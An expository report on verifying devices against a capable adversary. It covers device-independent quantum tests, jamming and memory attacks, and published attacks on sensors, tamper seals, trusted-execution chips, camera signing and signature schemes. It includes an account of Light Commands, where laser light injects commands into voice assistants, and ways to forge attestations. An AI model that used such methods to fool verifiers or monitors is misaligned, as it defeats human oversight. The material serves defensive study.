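Computers emit nothing comparable. The closest case is a data centre that runs on its own hidden reactor. To power the 6-megawatt hall, the reactor would have to produce about 18 megawatts of heat, and at that power it would cause about 25 reactions a day in a one-tonne detector 25 metres away. At ground level, so few reactions would be hard to distinguish from the effects of cosmic rays, and detecting them would show only that the reactor was running.

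## Quantum tests that do not trust the device

The antineutrino detector at San Onofre gave good evidence about its reactor because the physicists who ran it trusted the detector. Quantum cryptographers study a harder case, in which an enemy may have built the equipment and may know more physics than its users. They use device-independent tests, which rely only on what goes into a device and what comes out, not on claims about how it works. They also define the enemy mathematically, by stating exactly what it cannot do. The resulting guarantees are strong, but they cover few kinds of fact and require rooms that let no signal out.

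### A game for two devices

The basic test is a game called CHSH, after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. A verifier places two devices too far apart to signal to each other during a round. In each round the verifier asks each device one of two questions, chosen at random, and the device must immediately answer +1 or −1. One device's answers to its two questions are labeled A₁ and A₂, and the other's are labeled B₁ and B₂. The devices win the round if their answers match, unless the verifier asked for A₁ and B₂, in which case they win if their answers differ.

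Suppose someone loaded both devices with answers beforehand. To win every round, the devices would need answers that satisfy A₁ = B₁, B₁ = A₂, A₂ = B₂ and B₂ ≠ A₁. The first three conditions make B₂ equal to A₁, which contradicts the fourth. The devices therefore lose on at least one of the four combinations of questions and win at most 75 percent of rounds. Switching between lists of answers doesn't help, because no list does better than 75 percent.

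Physicists usually report a score, S, instead of the fraction of rounds won. If E(AB) is the average product of two answers, then

S = E(A₁B₁) + E(A₂B₁) + E(A₂B₂) − E(A₁B₂)

A pair of devices that wins a fraction w of its rounds scores 8w − 4, so pre-arranged answers score at most 2.

Quantum devices can score higher. *The ultimate physical limits of privacy* (Ekert and Renner, 2014) describes how to play with pairs of entangled photons. If the devices measure polarization along directions an angle θ apart, their answers match with probability cos²θ. One device measures at 0° for A₁ and 45° for A₂, and the other at 22.5° for B₁ and 67.5° for B₂. Three of the four combinations are 22.5° apart, so the answers match 85.4 percent of the time. The directions for A₁ and B₂ are 67.5° apart, so those answers differ 85.4 percent of the time. The score is 2√2, or about 2.83, which the mathematician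 Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 is the highest score quantum devices can reach.

The no-signalling principle by itself would allow a score of 4. Ekert and Renner imagine "magic" coins that obey all four conditions in every round. Each coin still lands heads half the time, whatever happens to the other, so nobody could use the coins to send a message. No known physical process behaves like this, but undiscovered physics might include one without allowing faster-than-light signals. Cryptographers who want to be safe against unknown physics therefore assume only that their opponent obeys the no-signalling principle.

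### Why a high score means unpredictable answers

An enemy who builds both devices could know their answers by loading them with a list of answers, but the devices would then score no more than 2. A higher score shows that no such list exists, whoever built them. The enemy might still have partial knowledge of the answers, and Ekert and Renner derive a limit on it without using quantum theory.

Let Z be the enemy's prediction of A₁, and let ε be the fraction of rounds the devices lose, the same for each combination of questions. Since A₁ and B₁ differ only with probability ε, a prediction that is good for A₁ must be almost as good for B₁:

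Pr(Z = A₁) − Pr(Z = B₁) ≤ ε

The same reasoning leads from B₁ to A₂, from A₂ to B₂, and finally from B₂ to the opposite of A₁. Adding the four steps gives

Pr(Z = A₁) − Pr(Z ≠ A₁) ≤ 4ε

A prediction that was nearly always right about A₁ would also have to be nearly always right about its opposite, which is impossible. The two probabilities add up to one, and ε equals (4 − S)/8, so the enemy's chance of guessing correctly is at most

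(1 + 4ε)/2 = 3/2 − S/4

The argument needs the no-signalling principle because it assumes that the question put to one device does not change how often Z matches the other device's answer.

At a score of 2√2 this limit is about 0.79, but an enemy confined to quantum theory can guess correctly only half the time. Hänggi (2010), in *Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution*, explains that only one entangled state, the singlet, reaches 2√2, and that nothing else can be correlated with it. For a lower score S, the quantum limit is ½ + ½√(2 − S²/4).

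| Score S | Rounds won | Best guess, quantum enemy | Best guess, enemy limited only by no-signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 81% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 2√2 | 85% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 100% | Quantum theory forbids this score | 0.50 |

Guarding against unknown physics therefore reduces the unpredictability that the test can guarantee. At a score of 2√2, each answer contains one full bit of unpredictability against a quantum enemy, but only about a third of a bit against the stronger one. These figures use the standard measure, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the enemy's best guess is right.

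Asking more questions lowers the limit on the enemy's chance of guessing correctly. If each device has n possible questions, with measurement directions spaced more closely as n grows, the limit is about 0.56 for n = 10 and 0.506 for n = 100. However, the chain of reasoning has 2n steps, and each step adds error. With 100 questions, an error rate of half a percent per step makes the limit worthless.

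Carroll's argument that physicists already know the laws of everyday matter has a loophole, because quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern. A high score also limits how well any such pattern could predict the answers, unless the pattern also governs which questions are asked.

### Keys that are safe from unknown physics

If Alice and Bob share a string of secret random bits, called a key, they can use it to send each other messages that nobody else can read. In ordinary quantum key distribution, an eavesdropper, Eve, disturbs the particles when she measures them, and Alice and Bob notice. But this assumes that quantum theory correctly describes how much she must disturb the particles to learn a given amount.

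*No Signalling and Quantum Key Distribution* (Barrett, Hardy and Kent, 2005) describes how Alice and Bob can share a secret bit even if the eavesdropper, Eve, can break the laws of quantum mechanics, as long as nothing she does allows signals faster than light. Alice and Bob share M × N² entangled pairs, and each measures their particle from every pair along one of N directions chosen at random. They then announce the directions. From the pairs they measured along the same or neighbouring directions, they pick one at random, keep its results secret and announce the results of all the other pairs. If any of the other closely aligned pairs failed to give opposite results, they start again. Otherwise, the unannounced results give them one secret bit. Eve cannot tell in advance which pair they will keep, so she would have to tamper with many pairs to have a good chance of learning the bit, and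 the announced results would then expose her.

With N = 100 and M = 32, this takes 320,000 entangled pairs and a noise-free channel to produce a single bit, so the scheme was never practical. It matters because its guarantee holds if either quantum theory is correct or faster-than-light signals are impossible. Either principle could conceivably fail while the other held. Barrett, Hardy and Kent point out that a scheme guaranteed by either principle therefore deserves more trust than one that depends on only one of them. In the bound on false readings given earlier, such a scheme makes the chance that the laws fail smaller, because both would have to fail.

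*Full security of quantum key distribution from no-signaling constraints* (Masanes, Renner and colleagues, 2018) gave a complete security proof for a scheme that tolerates noise. The scheme still requires that no measurement influence any other. Alice and Bob can ensure this by using a separate, isolated device for every measurement, but a million entangled pairs would then need two million devices. Otherwise, they have to assume that the devices have no memory.

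The requirement to isolate every measurement comes from the last stage of making a key. Eve may know something about the raw bits, so Alice and Bob compress them into a shorter string she knows almost nothing about. For example, if Eve knows one of two bits but Alice and Bob don't know which, they can add the two and keep only whether the sum is odd or even. This step, called privacy amplification, works well against an Eve bound by quantum physics. In *The impossibility of non-signaling privacy amplification*, Hänggi, Renner and Wolf (2009) found that it can fail against an Eve limited only by the rule that she, Alice and Bob cannot signal to one another. She can attack many systems jointly and still learn about the compressed string. Isolating every measurement rules out such attacks.

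A recent result clearly shows the difference between the two kinds of opponent. In *Quantum key distribution using generalized contextuality against post-quantum eavesdroppers*, Centeno, Baldijão and colleagues (2026) studied schemes in which Alice sends single particles to Bob without entanglement. These schemes rely on facts about Alice's and Bob's equipment instead of no-signalling. For instance, Alice may have two random procedures for preparing particles that no measurement can tell apart. If that is really true of every possible measurement, it also limits Eve, whatever physics she knows.

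In one of their examples, Alice encodes three random bits in a particle, and Bob tries to recover whichever bit he chooses. The particle must not reveal whether the sum of any two bits, or of all three, is odd or even. Earlier work found that Alice and Bob can obtain about 0.255 secret bits per round against a quantum Eve. Centeno and colleagues could certify none against a post-quantum Eve. In another example, no-signalling conditions alone gave a key rate of at least 0.41 bits per round, and adding one further equivalence between Alice's preparations raised that bound to 0.59. Both calculations assume that Eve attacks each round separately.

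### What the user still has to trust

Centeno and colleagues write that device independence "does not eliminate trust, it relocates it." Much of what the verifier must still trust is the way the questions are chosen. If the device that answers B₁ or B₂ receives the other device's question in advance, the pair can win every round using a list of prepared answers. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the test if its random questions come from a generator that the adversary supplied.

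Perfect randomness isn't necessary. Ekert and Renner describe proofs that anyone can turn slightly unpredictable choices into fully random ones, even with untrusted devices and however small the initial unpredictability. But the choices must be at least slightly unpredictable to begin with. Ekert and Renner call the ability to make such choices free will, and describe it as "our most valuable asset". No statistical test on the choices can establish that they are unpredictable, because a sequence the enemy computed beforehand can look perfectly random.

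The verifier must also count rounds in which a device gives no answer. Suppose the enemy guesses beforehand whether the verifier will ask one device for A₁ or A₂, and programs that device to falsely report that its detector missed the photon whenever the guess is wrong. The other device is programmed with the same guess. In the half of the rounds that remain, the guess is right, so the two devices can win every time. If the verifier discarded the incomplete rounds, devices with no quantum parts could score 4.

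Shielding is the most demanding assumption. A device with a hidden transmitter can play the game honestly, score just as high, and radio its answers to its maker. Placing the devices too far apart for light to travel between them during a round stops them from communicating in that time, but it doesn't stop them from transmitting afterwards. Barrett, Hardy and Kent acknowledge that one can construct a consistent theory in which the details of every measurement spread outward at the speed of light for Eve to collect. Secret keys would be impossible in that theory, even though no signal travels faster than light. Barrett and his colleagues exclude it by assuming that no information about what happens in Alice's and Bob's laboratories later reaches Eve.

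A device can also leak secrets through the answers it is supposed to give. *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Barrett, Colbeck and Kent, 2012) considers a malicious manufacturer whose devices behave perfectly on the first day but record their results. On the second day, Alice and Bob use the same devices to make another key and, as usual, announce some of the results as a test. The devices put bits of the first day's key among those results. This lowers the test score slightly, but the manufacturer can hide the drop by selling equipment that is less noisy than advertised.

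Encrypting the announced results would stop this version of the attack. But the maker can also program the device to make the whole procedure fail on a day that encodes part of the key. If the device is used at most 1,000 times, the date of a single failure can reveal only about 10 bits. Alice faces another risk if she deals with several people. A shop that used such a device to receive one customer's card number could leak the number the next day to another customer who was working for the manufacturer.

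The complete defence against memory attacks is to destroy each device after use or lock it away for as long as its secrets matter. Even destruction might not protect the secrets, because a manufacturer could design a device whose chemical composition changes with the bits it produces, so that its remains would reveal them. *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) still listed a full solution to memory attacks as an open question, and noted that experimenters take the shielding for granted. Tan (2023), in *Memory effects in device-dependent and device-independent cryptography*, adds that memory can undermine several standard proof methods even when a device is used for only one run.

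A verifier is less exposed to these attacks than someone who has to keep secrets for a long time. The random numbers it sends to a meter or a chip as challenges only have to be unpredictable until it sends them, so it does no harm if a device leaks them the next day.

### Does relativity really forbid all signalling?

The guarantees against post-quantum opponents depend on the no-signalling principle, which physicists usually justify by the light-speed limit. With three or more parties, however, the light-speed limit is a weaker constraint than the principle.

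Suppose Alice and Charlie are 2 kilometres apart, with Bob halfway between them, and all three act at the same moment. Alice and Charlie each toss a coin. If Bob presses a button, the two coins always match, and if he doesn't, they are unrelated. Each coin lands heads half the time in either case, so neither Alice nor Charlie can tell alone what Bob did. To find out, they would have to compare results, which takes at least 3.3 microseconds, the time light needs to travel from each of them to the midpoint. Wherever they compare, a light signal from Bob could have arrived by then. Bob has therefore influenced a distant correlation instantly without sending a message faster than light.

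Jacob Grunhaus, Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich proposed this possibility in 1996 and called it jamming. If X and Z are Alice's and Charlie's results and B is Bob's choice, *Theories with no superluminal signaling have greater information-processing power* (2024) defines it by three conditions:

P(XZ | B) ≠ P(XZ), P(X | B) = P(X), P(Z | B) = P(Z)

The full no-signalling principle forbids the inequality. Relativity forbids it only if Alice and Charlie could compare their results somewhere that light from Bob has not yet reached. In *Relativistic Causality vs. No-Signaling as the limiting paradigm for correlations*, Horodecki and Ramanathan (2016) asked whether the usual no-signalling equations match what relativity requires. Later work has explored how much security is lost if the equations are stricter than relativity requires.

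Salazar, Kamon and colleagues (2017), in *Relativistic Causal correlations and their properties*, showed that if relativity is the only limit, then in any two-party test of this kind Bob can reach the highest possible score with Alice and with Charlie at the same time. If Charlie is an eavesdropper, she can then hold a copy of Bob's results while Alice and Bob see a perfect score. They did not rule out secure schemes, because they also found some three-party tests in which a high score still restricts what an outsider can know. Eckstein, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *The operational no-signalling constraints and their implications*, extended the threat to any number of parties. In suitable layouts, a jammer could change the correlations among all the parties without affecting the results of any smaller group, so nobody would notice until everyone compared results.

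Physicists disagree about whether jamming could exist. Mirjam Weilenmann argued in 2025 that any physical mechanism for it would probably allow faster-than-light signals after all, and Eckstein and colleagues reject her argument. In *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling* (2026), Ramanathan, Xie and colleagues settled an important part of the question, which is whether jamming can be added to quantum theory without changing the theory's description of physical states.

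The proof starts with two uncorrelated particles, each in a definite quantum state. Jamming must not change either particle's own statistics, and these particles have no correlation to alter, so jamming leaves them unchanged. Every other quantum state is a mathematical combination of these simple ones, so a jamming operation that follows the usual linear rules and never produces negative probabilities must leave every state unchanged. If the operation instead varied with the state it acts on, a fourth person far away could choose how the state came about, and Alice and Charlie could read that choice from their results before light from that person could reach them.

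Jamming is therefore possible only if quantum states are the wrong description of nature. This reassures a user who worries about better engineering, but it doesn't protect against a prover who can exploit new physical laws, the opponent these schemes were meant to stop. Ramanathan and colleagues found complete attacks by such a prover on two device-independent schemes that are secure under full no-signalling. One is bit commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, where the cheat could reveal either answer almost at will. They conclude that a security claim has to specify where and when each measurement happens, as well as its statistics.

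### Do the laws of physics leak every secret?

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenges the assumption that laboratories are sealed. In *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* (2018), he argues that a theorem establishing such a guarantee would list the laws of physics and the physical actions of Alice and Bob, then derive secrecy from them. The published proofs instead assume that certain actions are secret, and they leave out Maxwell's equations even though the equipment is full of electronics. Under those equations, every moving charge affects the field around it, and a metal enclosure only scrambles the signal. If no physical actions can satisfy the secrecy assumption, the theorems are true but do not apply to any physical system.

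Bernstein illustrates this with an attack in which Eve sets up a large array of radio receivers, along with cameras and microphones to record the objects that reflect the signals. For about a million dollars a year, she can store a gigabyte of data every second. Later, perhaps after many years, she works out which secrets most likely produced the data. Bernstein thinks the recordings would probably contain enough information to identify the keys, though he has no experimental evidence that the attack works. He also cites the holographic principle, a conjecture from quantum gravity research that a distant surface encodes everything that happens inside it.

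Renes and Renner (2020), in *Are quantum cryptographic security claims vacuous?*, reply that his picture of information is too classical. They have no counterargument if the devices that store the secrets obey classical physics, where Eve can read a field without affecting its source. But in quantum theory, leaking information always disturbs the system it leaks from.

A trapped ion can store a bit in one of two electronic states. A leak copies the bit into the surroundings, for example as radiation. If the ion is in one of the two states, the copying doesn't detectably change it. But Alice can also prepare the ion in a superposition, a combination of both states with a definite relation, or phase, between them. Copying destroys the phase, and she can measure this loss.

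A simple model shows how tight the connection is. Let v be the overlap between the two conditions in which the leak can leave the surroundings, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if Eve can tell them apart perfectly. Then

chance of a phase error = (1 − v)/2

Eve's best guess of the bit = (1 + √(1 − v²))/2

If Eve can read the bit with certainty, half of the phase tests fail. If one test in 10,000 fails, she can guess the bit correctly at most 51 percent of the time. If one test in 100 fails, the limit rises to about 60 percent, so the hardware must have a very low error rate.

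Renes and Renner use a second theorem to show how good hardware can perform nearly perfectly. If the basic operations of a quantum computer have error rates below a certain threshold, and the errors are almost independent, error correction can make the whole computation as accurate as anyone wants. A computation with almost no disturbance has leaked almost nothing, so Alice and Bob could process their secrets on such a machine, or on a simpler one that corrects only phase errors, without Eve's radio receivers recording anything useful.

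They concede that this holds only within quantum theory. A future theory, perhaps one that includes gravity, could make leakage inevitable. They give the example of the de Broglie–Bohm version of quantum mechanics, in which particles have definite positions that nobody can observe in full. If someone found a way to read those positions, secrets could leak without any disturbance. They answer the objection from the holographic principle by saying that no theory of quantum gravity is yet precise enough to describe cryptographic hardware, so nobody can state the security claim within such a theory, let alone prove or refute it.

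Bernstein is right about the equipment people can buy. Its secrets pass through ordinary electronics, the standard proofs do not cover what those electronics emit, and the phrase "guaranteed by the laws of physics" is false advertising. He does not establish that every possible device leaks, and Renes and Renner have a good argument that quantum theory allows devices that don't. But their solution still requires trusting the hardware, because Alice and Bob have to know that their operations are accurate and that the errors are not secretly coordinated, and both depend on what happens inside the machine. The solution also does not protect against a prover who can exploit physics beyond quantum theory.

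### What experimenters have achieved

When Ekert and Renner wrote in 2014, no single experiment had closed all the loopholes in the game. Photons can be sent over long distances, but detectors missed too many of them. Measuring a trapped ion almost always produces a result, but experimenters had not entangled ions over long enough distances. Eckstein and colleagues note that in some later tests about 3 microseconds passed between choosing a question and recording the answer. Light covers 900 metres in that time, so the experimenters had to put their devices more than a kilometre apart.

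A team at Delft closed the main loopholes in a single experiment in 2015, using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They measured a score of 2.42 ± 0.20 over only 245 rounds. Others soon repeated the result with photons, and physicists then began to use the game to produce random numbers and keys.

| Experiment | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the American standards institute, 2018 | Photon detectors 187 m apart | 1,024 random bits from about 10 minutes of data |
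| University of Science and Technology of China, 2018 | Photon detectors | 62 million random bits in 96 hours |
| Oxford, 2022 | Trapped ions 2 m apart | A secret key of 95,628 bits in about 8 hours |
| NIST and the University of Colorado, 2025 | Photon detectors 110 m apart | 512 random bits per run, in 7,434 of 7,454 runs |
| University of Science and Technology of China, 2026 | Single atoms linked by 11 km of fibre | About 0.11 secret bits per entangled pair, from 1.2 million pairs in 624 hours |

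The 2018 NIST experiment is the most relevant when the party being checked understands physics better than the checker, because its analysis assumed that signals cannot travel faster than light but did not assume that quantum theory limits the adversary. Its bits differed from perfectly random ones by at most one part in a trillion. The Chinese experiment of the same year produced bits about a hundred times faster, but its proof assumed that the adversary is limited by quantum theory.

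Secret keys are much harder to produce than random numbers because both users need almost identical strings. The Oxford ions reached a score of about 2.68, high enough for a key, but light crosses the 2 metres between them in 7 nanoseconds. The team therefore had to trust its shielding, rather than the light-speed limit, to stop the devices from communicating. The Chinese team worked over a much more useful distance in 2026, but at a rate equivalent to one secret bit every 17 seconds. Both experiments assume that Eve obeys quantum theory. No one has produced a practical key that is secure against an Eve limited only by no-signalling.

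### Where the tests apply

A high score certifies that two devices share entanglement and that nobody could fully predict their answers. With enough rounds and good shielding, it can also certify a secret key. These are all facts about the devices' own answers. The score cannot show whether the next room holds a nuclear warhead, because nothing in the game depends on what is there.

A verifier can still use these tests. If the prover supplies a random number generator, the verifier can run it in a shielded room of its own, with questions the prover cannot predict, and safely use the output as challenges. Some of the position checks described earlier use the game to avoid trusting a photon source. A certified key could also keep the prover from forging readings from the sealed room's meter on their way to the verifier's office, but it would not show whether the meter had been spoofed into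 reading zero.

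## Attacks on sensors, seals and signing keys

People with ordinary knowledge of physics have fooled sensors, opened and reclosed seals without visible damage, and extracted signing keys from chips, often with equipment that costs less than a good laptop. A prover that understands physics better could do at least as much. The published attacks do not show how often attacks succeed, because researchers pick promising targets and rarely publish failures. Reported costs also tend to include the equipment but not the months of skilled work needed for a first success.

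### Microphones and satellite receivers

*Light Commands* (2020) describes how researchers silently sent voice commands to voice assistants by varying the brightness of a beam of light to match a recording. The microphone turned these variations into the electrical signal that real speech would have produced. The commands worked from more than 100 metres away and through clear glass windows, on devices that used Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Portal. Through these devices, the researchers could also compromise connected locks and cars.

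The researchers wrote that understanding the physics better would help both attackers and defenders, which suggests that they did not fully know why the attack worked. They also thought light might cause false readings in motion sensors, and that heat from a laser could inject false signals into other kinds of sensor. An attacker can evidently use an effect before anyone has explained it, just as Thompson's search procedure found a working circuit that no designer would have predicted.

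An attacker can fake satellite navigation signals without exploiting any surprising physical effect. GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are extremely weak at the ground, and the format of the civilian signal is public. A nearby transmitter can therefore imitate the satellites and overpower their signals. In 2013, with the crew's consent, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used a briefcase-sized device to steer an $80 million yacht off course in the Mediterranean while the instruments on the bridge showed nothing wrong.

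Many clocks also take their time from GPS, so false signals can shift the timestamps on a meter's readings. Since 2025 Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation data, which lets a receiver reject forged data. But an attacker can still record the genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly late, which changes the position or time the receiver calculates even though every signature is valid.

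### Quantum detectors under bright light

Lars Lydersen and colleagues took complete control of the detectors in two commercial quantum key distribution systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies, and reported the attack in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010). Such systems ought to be harder to attack, because their security proofs rely on the disturbance that an eavesdropper causes by measuring the sender's photons.

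The detectors could register a single photon, but under strong, steady light they lost that ability and became ordinary light meters that responded only to pulses above a certain brightness. Eve could then measure Alice's photons herself and use bright pulses to make Bob's detectors register the same results. Bob would see no unusual errors, and Eve would know the key. An earlier attack on a modified commercial system had given an eavesdropper only a small advantage. In 2011 another team recorded an entire key from a 290-metre link while everything its users monitored looked normal.

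The attack was consistent with quantum mechanics. Eve disturbed Alice's photons, but Bob never measured them. The security proof assumed that Bob's detectors responded to single photons, but the bright light stopped them from doing so.

The first repairs were disputed. Some engineers argued that correctly operated detectors of this type would resist the attack, and the argument continued in a published comment and reply. *Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light* (2008), a paper on a different type of detector, cites both. *Countermeasure against tailored bright illumination attack for DPS-QKD* (2013) proposed a defence for one protocol. ID Quantique tried randomly varying its detectors' sensitivity, but in 2016 a team that included company staff reported that a modified attack still worked.

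In 2012, theorists proposed a more lasting repair that doesn't require trusting the detectors at all. Alice and Bob both send photons to a measuring station between them, and the security proof holds even if Eve owns the station. Correct results show only whether Alice's and Bob's bits match, which doesn't help Eve because she knows neither bit. If she reports false results, they cause errors that show up when Alice and Bob compare a sample of their bits. No attack on the detectors can succeed, including those that nobody has discovered. Alice and Bob still have to trust their own light sources, and researchers have since found ways to attack those.

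### Seals

A verifier who leaves a meter in the prover's building usually puts a seal on it. The seal should show afterwards if someone got in, but unlike a lock, it does not keep anyone out. Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a copy, without leaving evidence that an inspector would find.

Roger Johnston led a team that studied seals for many years at two US national laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. An early paper, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covers 79 types without electronics, all of which the team learned to defeat with quick, low-tech methods. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports a more thorough assessment of many more types. The team eventually studied 244 types in detail, according to Argonne's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. More than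 half of these were in use for critical applications, and roughly 46 (about 19 percent) had a role in nuclear safeguards.

In one set of tests, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that defeating a seal took from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. Price made almost no difference. The most expensive seals in the laboratory's studies cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but on average each extra dollar added less than a second to the time needed.

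These defeat times are for someone who has already practised the attack, and they exclude the time needed to devise it. But a prover would have years to practise, and would not need to understand physics better than the checker to get past a seal that one person can defeat in four minutes with simple tools. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, concluded that every seal can be defeated and that manufacturers, vendors and users usually greatly overestimate how hard it is to do so.

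The team also thought that minor, cheap changes would dramatically improve many seals, and designed some of its own. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of a break-in until the inspector returns, which gives the intruder time to repair the damage. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* presents four devices that instead store the inspector's secret information and erase it as soon as someone opens the container. Rather than repair damage, an intruder would have to recreate a secret they have never seen. However, the seal needs a sensor to detect the opening, so a prover that can fool the sensor can open the container without erasing the secret.

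### Keys in chips that the prover owns

A seal protects a meter from outside tampering, but the security of the meter's signing key depends on the chip that holds it. The best-studied chips of this kind are server processors with a "trusted execution environment", a protected area designed to stop even the server's operator from reading or changing its contents. The processor encrypts the area's memory and signs a report, called an attestation, stating what software is running there. In principle, AI chips could use the same mechanism to report their work to a verifier.

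In 2025 researchers published three attacks on these systems. All of them used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory:

- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing less than 50 euros to reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost less than $1,000 and extracted an Intel server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.
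- TEE.fail, from an overlapping team, also cost less than $1,000 and worked on servers with the latest type of memory.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They cut it to about $1,000 with second-hand parts and no new physics. With an extracted key, they could sign reports about any software they liked. They could also run AI workloads with no protection and still pass the check for Nvidia's version of the technology. Nvidia's attestations were not tied to a particular machine, so they could borrow one from another computer, and a verifier could not tell which chip had produced it.

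The weakness was a deliberate compromise. These processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, so an attacker who watches for repetitions can work out what the data is. Intel's original version for personal computers used stronger encryption that varied each time, but it protected only a few hundred megabytes. A server may need a terabyte, and the stronger method would slow it down considerably. Intel told the TEE.fail team that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

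Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are outside what the product is meant to prevent. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. Intel pointed to a mode on its newer processors that gives some protection against Battering RAM, but the TEE.fail attack works on those generations too. Nvidia answered that physical security around the servers reduces the risk. Buyers could easily have missed the exclusion, because Nvidia had advertised protection against anyone with physical access to the servers, as Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) pointed out.

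Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a bank that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre, but not for a verifier whose prover owns the data centre. A recent defence, Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), has the same limitation. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware and proposes that organizations certify which machines they hold, so that users can avoid a server in an attacker's basement. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, but it assumes that nobody who might attack the organization's machines can touch them. If the organization is the prover, its certificate confirms only that the prover holds the machine.

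Some attacks need no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the master secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current protection scheme. AMD had designed the scheme so that a chip running old, insecure software could not produce the signature of an up-to-date one. Anyone with the master secret can get around this, because every version's key derives from it. The chip prevented software from reading the secret directly but not from altering it, and the researchers worked out its value from the effects of the changes. The attack began with a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the later steps depended on that known flaw.

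*Hello Again* (November 2026) described an attack on laptops that use a counter that can only go up to detect when someone has restored an old copy of their data. The attack exploits a weakness in how AMD's machines use the counter, so it can work even if the memory chip that holds the counter has no flaws. A meter that used a similar counter to show that nobody had rewound its log could be at similar risk.

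### A genuine signature on a false photograph

An attacker who can get a device to sign something false does not need to extract its key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to combine images from two Z6 IIIs, only one of which had the signing feature, into a photograph that passed as authentic. The attack required no special equipment. Nikon had described the feature as a beta version.

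Nikon suspended the service and decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, but cameras that already had the feature could keep signing images until they next connected to Nikon's service. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* adds that online checking tools still accepted the images because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. If a verifier's software also skipped that check, it would continue to accept readings from a meter that the verifier already knew was unreliable.

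### Breaking the mathematics of signatures

A prover with no access to a device might still forge its signature by calculation. Digital signatures are secure only if nobody knows how to solve certain mathematical problems quickly, and nobody has proved that doing so is impossible.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and aim to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

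The companies named no algorithm and did not mention signatures. The post-quantum standards replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which many devices use for signing. Intel's attestation keys, for example, use elliptic curves. Until the companies publish more, a cautious verifier should assume that the weaknesses could affect such signatures.

Three days earlier, American security agencies had judged that progress in AI had not yet put cryptography in urgent danger on a wide scale, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. This is less comforting for a verifier than for the public, since a prover might need to forge only one key. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a prover with AI of similar ability might find them too.

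Newer algorithms are not automatically safer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for standardization, and no system in use depended on it. The attack takes a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can easily check such a result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs messages they choose.

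Breaking a signature scheme does limited damage to old records, whereas breaking an encryption scheme lets an eavesdropper read messages stored years earlier. A verifier who received a signed reading in 2026 and kept a copy can still rely on the signature in 2030, even if the scheme has since been broken, provided that nobody could forge it in 2026. The break casts doubt only on readings that arrive after it and on archived readings that the prover could have altered. However, if the prover breaks the scheme in secret, the verifier may not know when the break happened.

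A meter could sign each reading twice, using two schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. This would not help against someone who extracts the keys from the meter, because they would get both at once.

### What failed in each case

None of these attacks broke a law of physics. Each one exploited a false assumption about a device, the attacker or a mathematical problem.

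| Attack | Assumption that failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Light on microphones | A microphone responds only to sound | An effect the designers had not considered |
| Bright light on quantum detectors | The detectors always respond to single photons | An effect the designers had not considered, which made the proof's model of the device wrong |
| Defeated seals | Opening a seal leaves noticeable damage | A wrong model of the device |
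| False satellite signals | Only satellites send signals in this format | A known weakness |
| Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail | Attackers cannot get at the memory | A known weakness that the makers excluded |
| Shen and Qin's attack on AMD chips | Software cannot learn the master secret | A design error in the device |
| Nikon's camera | The camera signs only its own authentic photographs | A design error in the device |
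| Attack on HAWK | The mathematical problem is hard enough | A mistake in mathematics, with no device involved |

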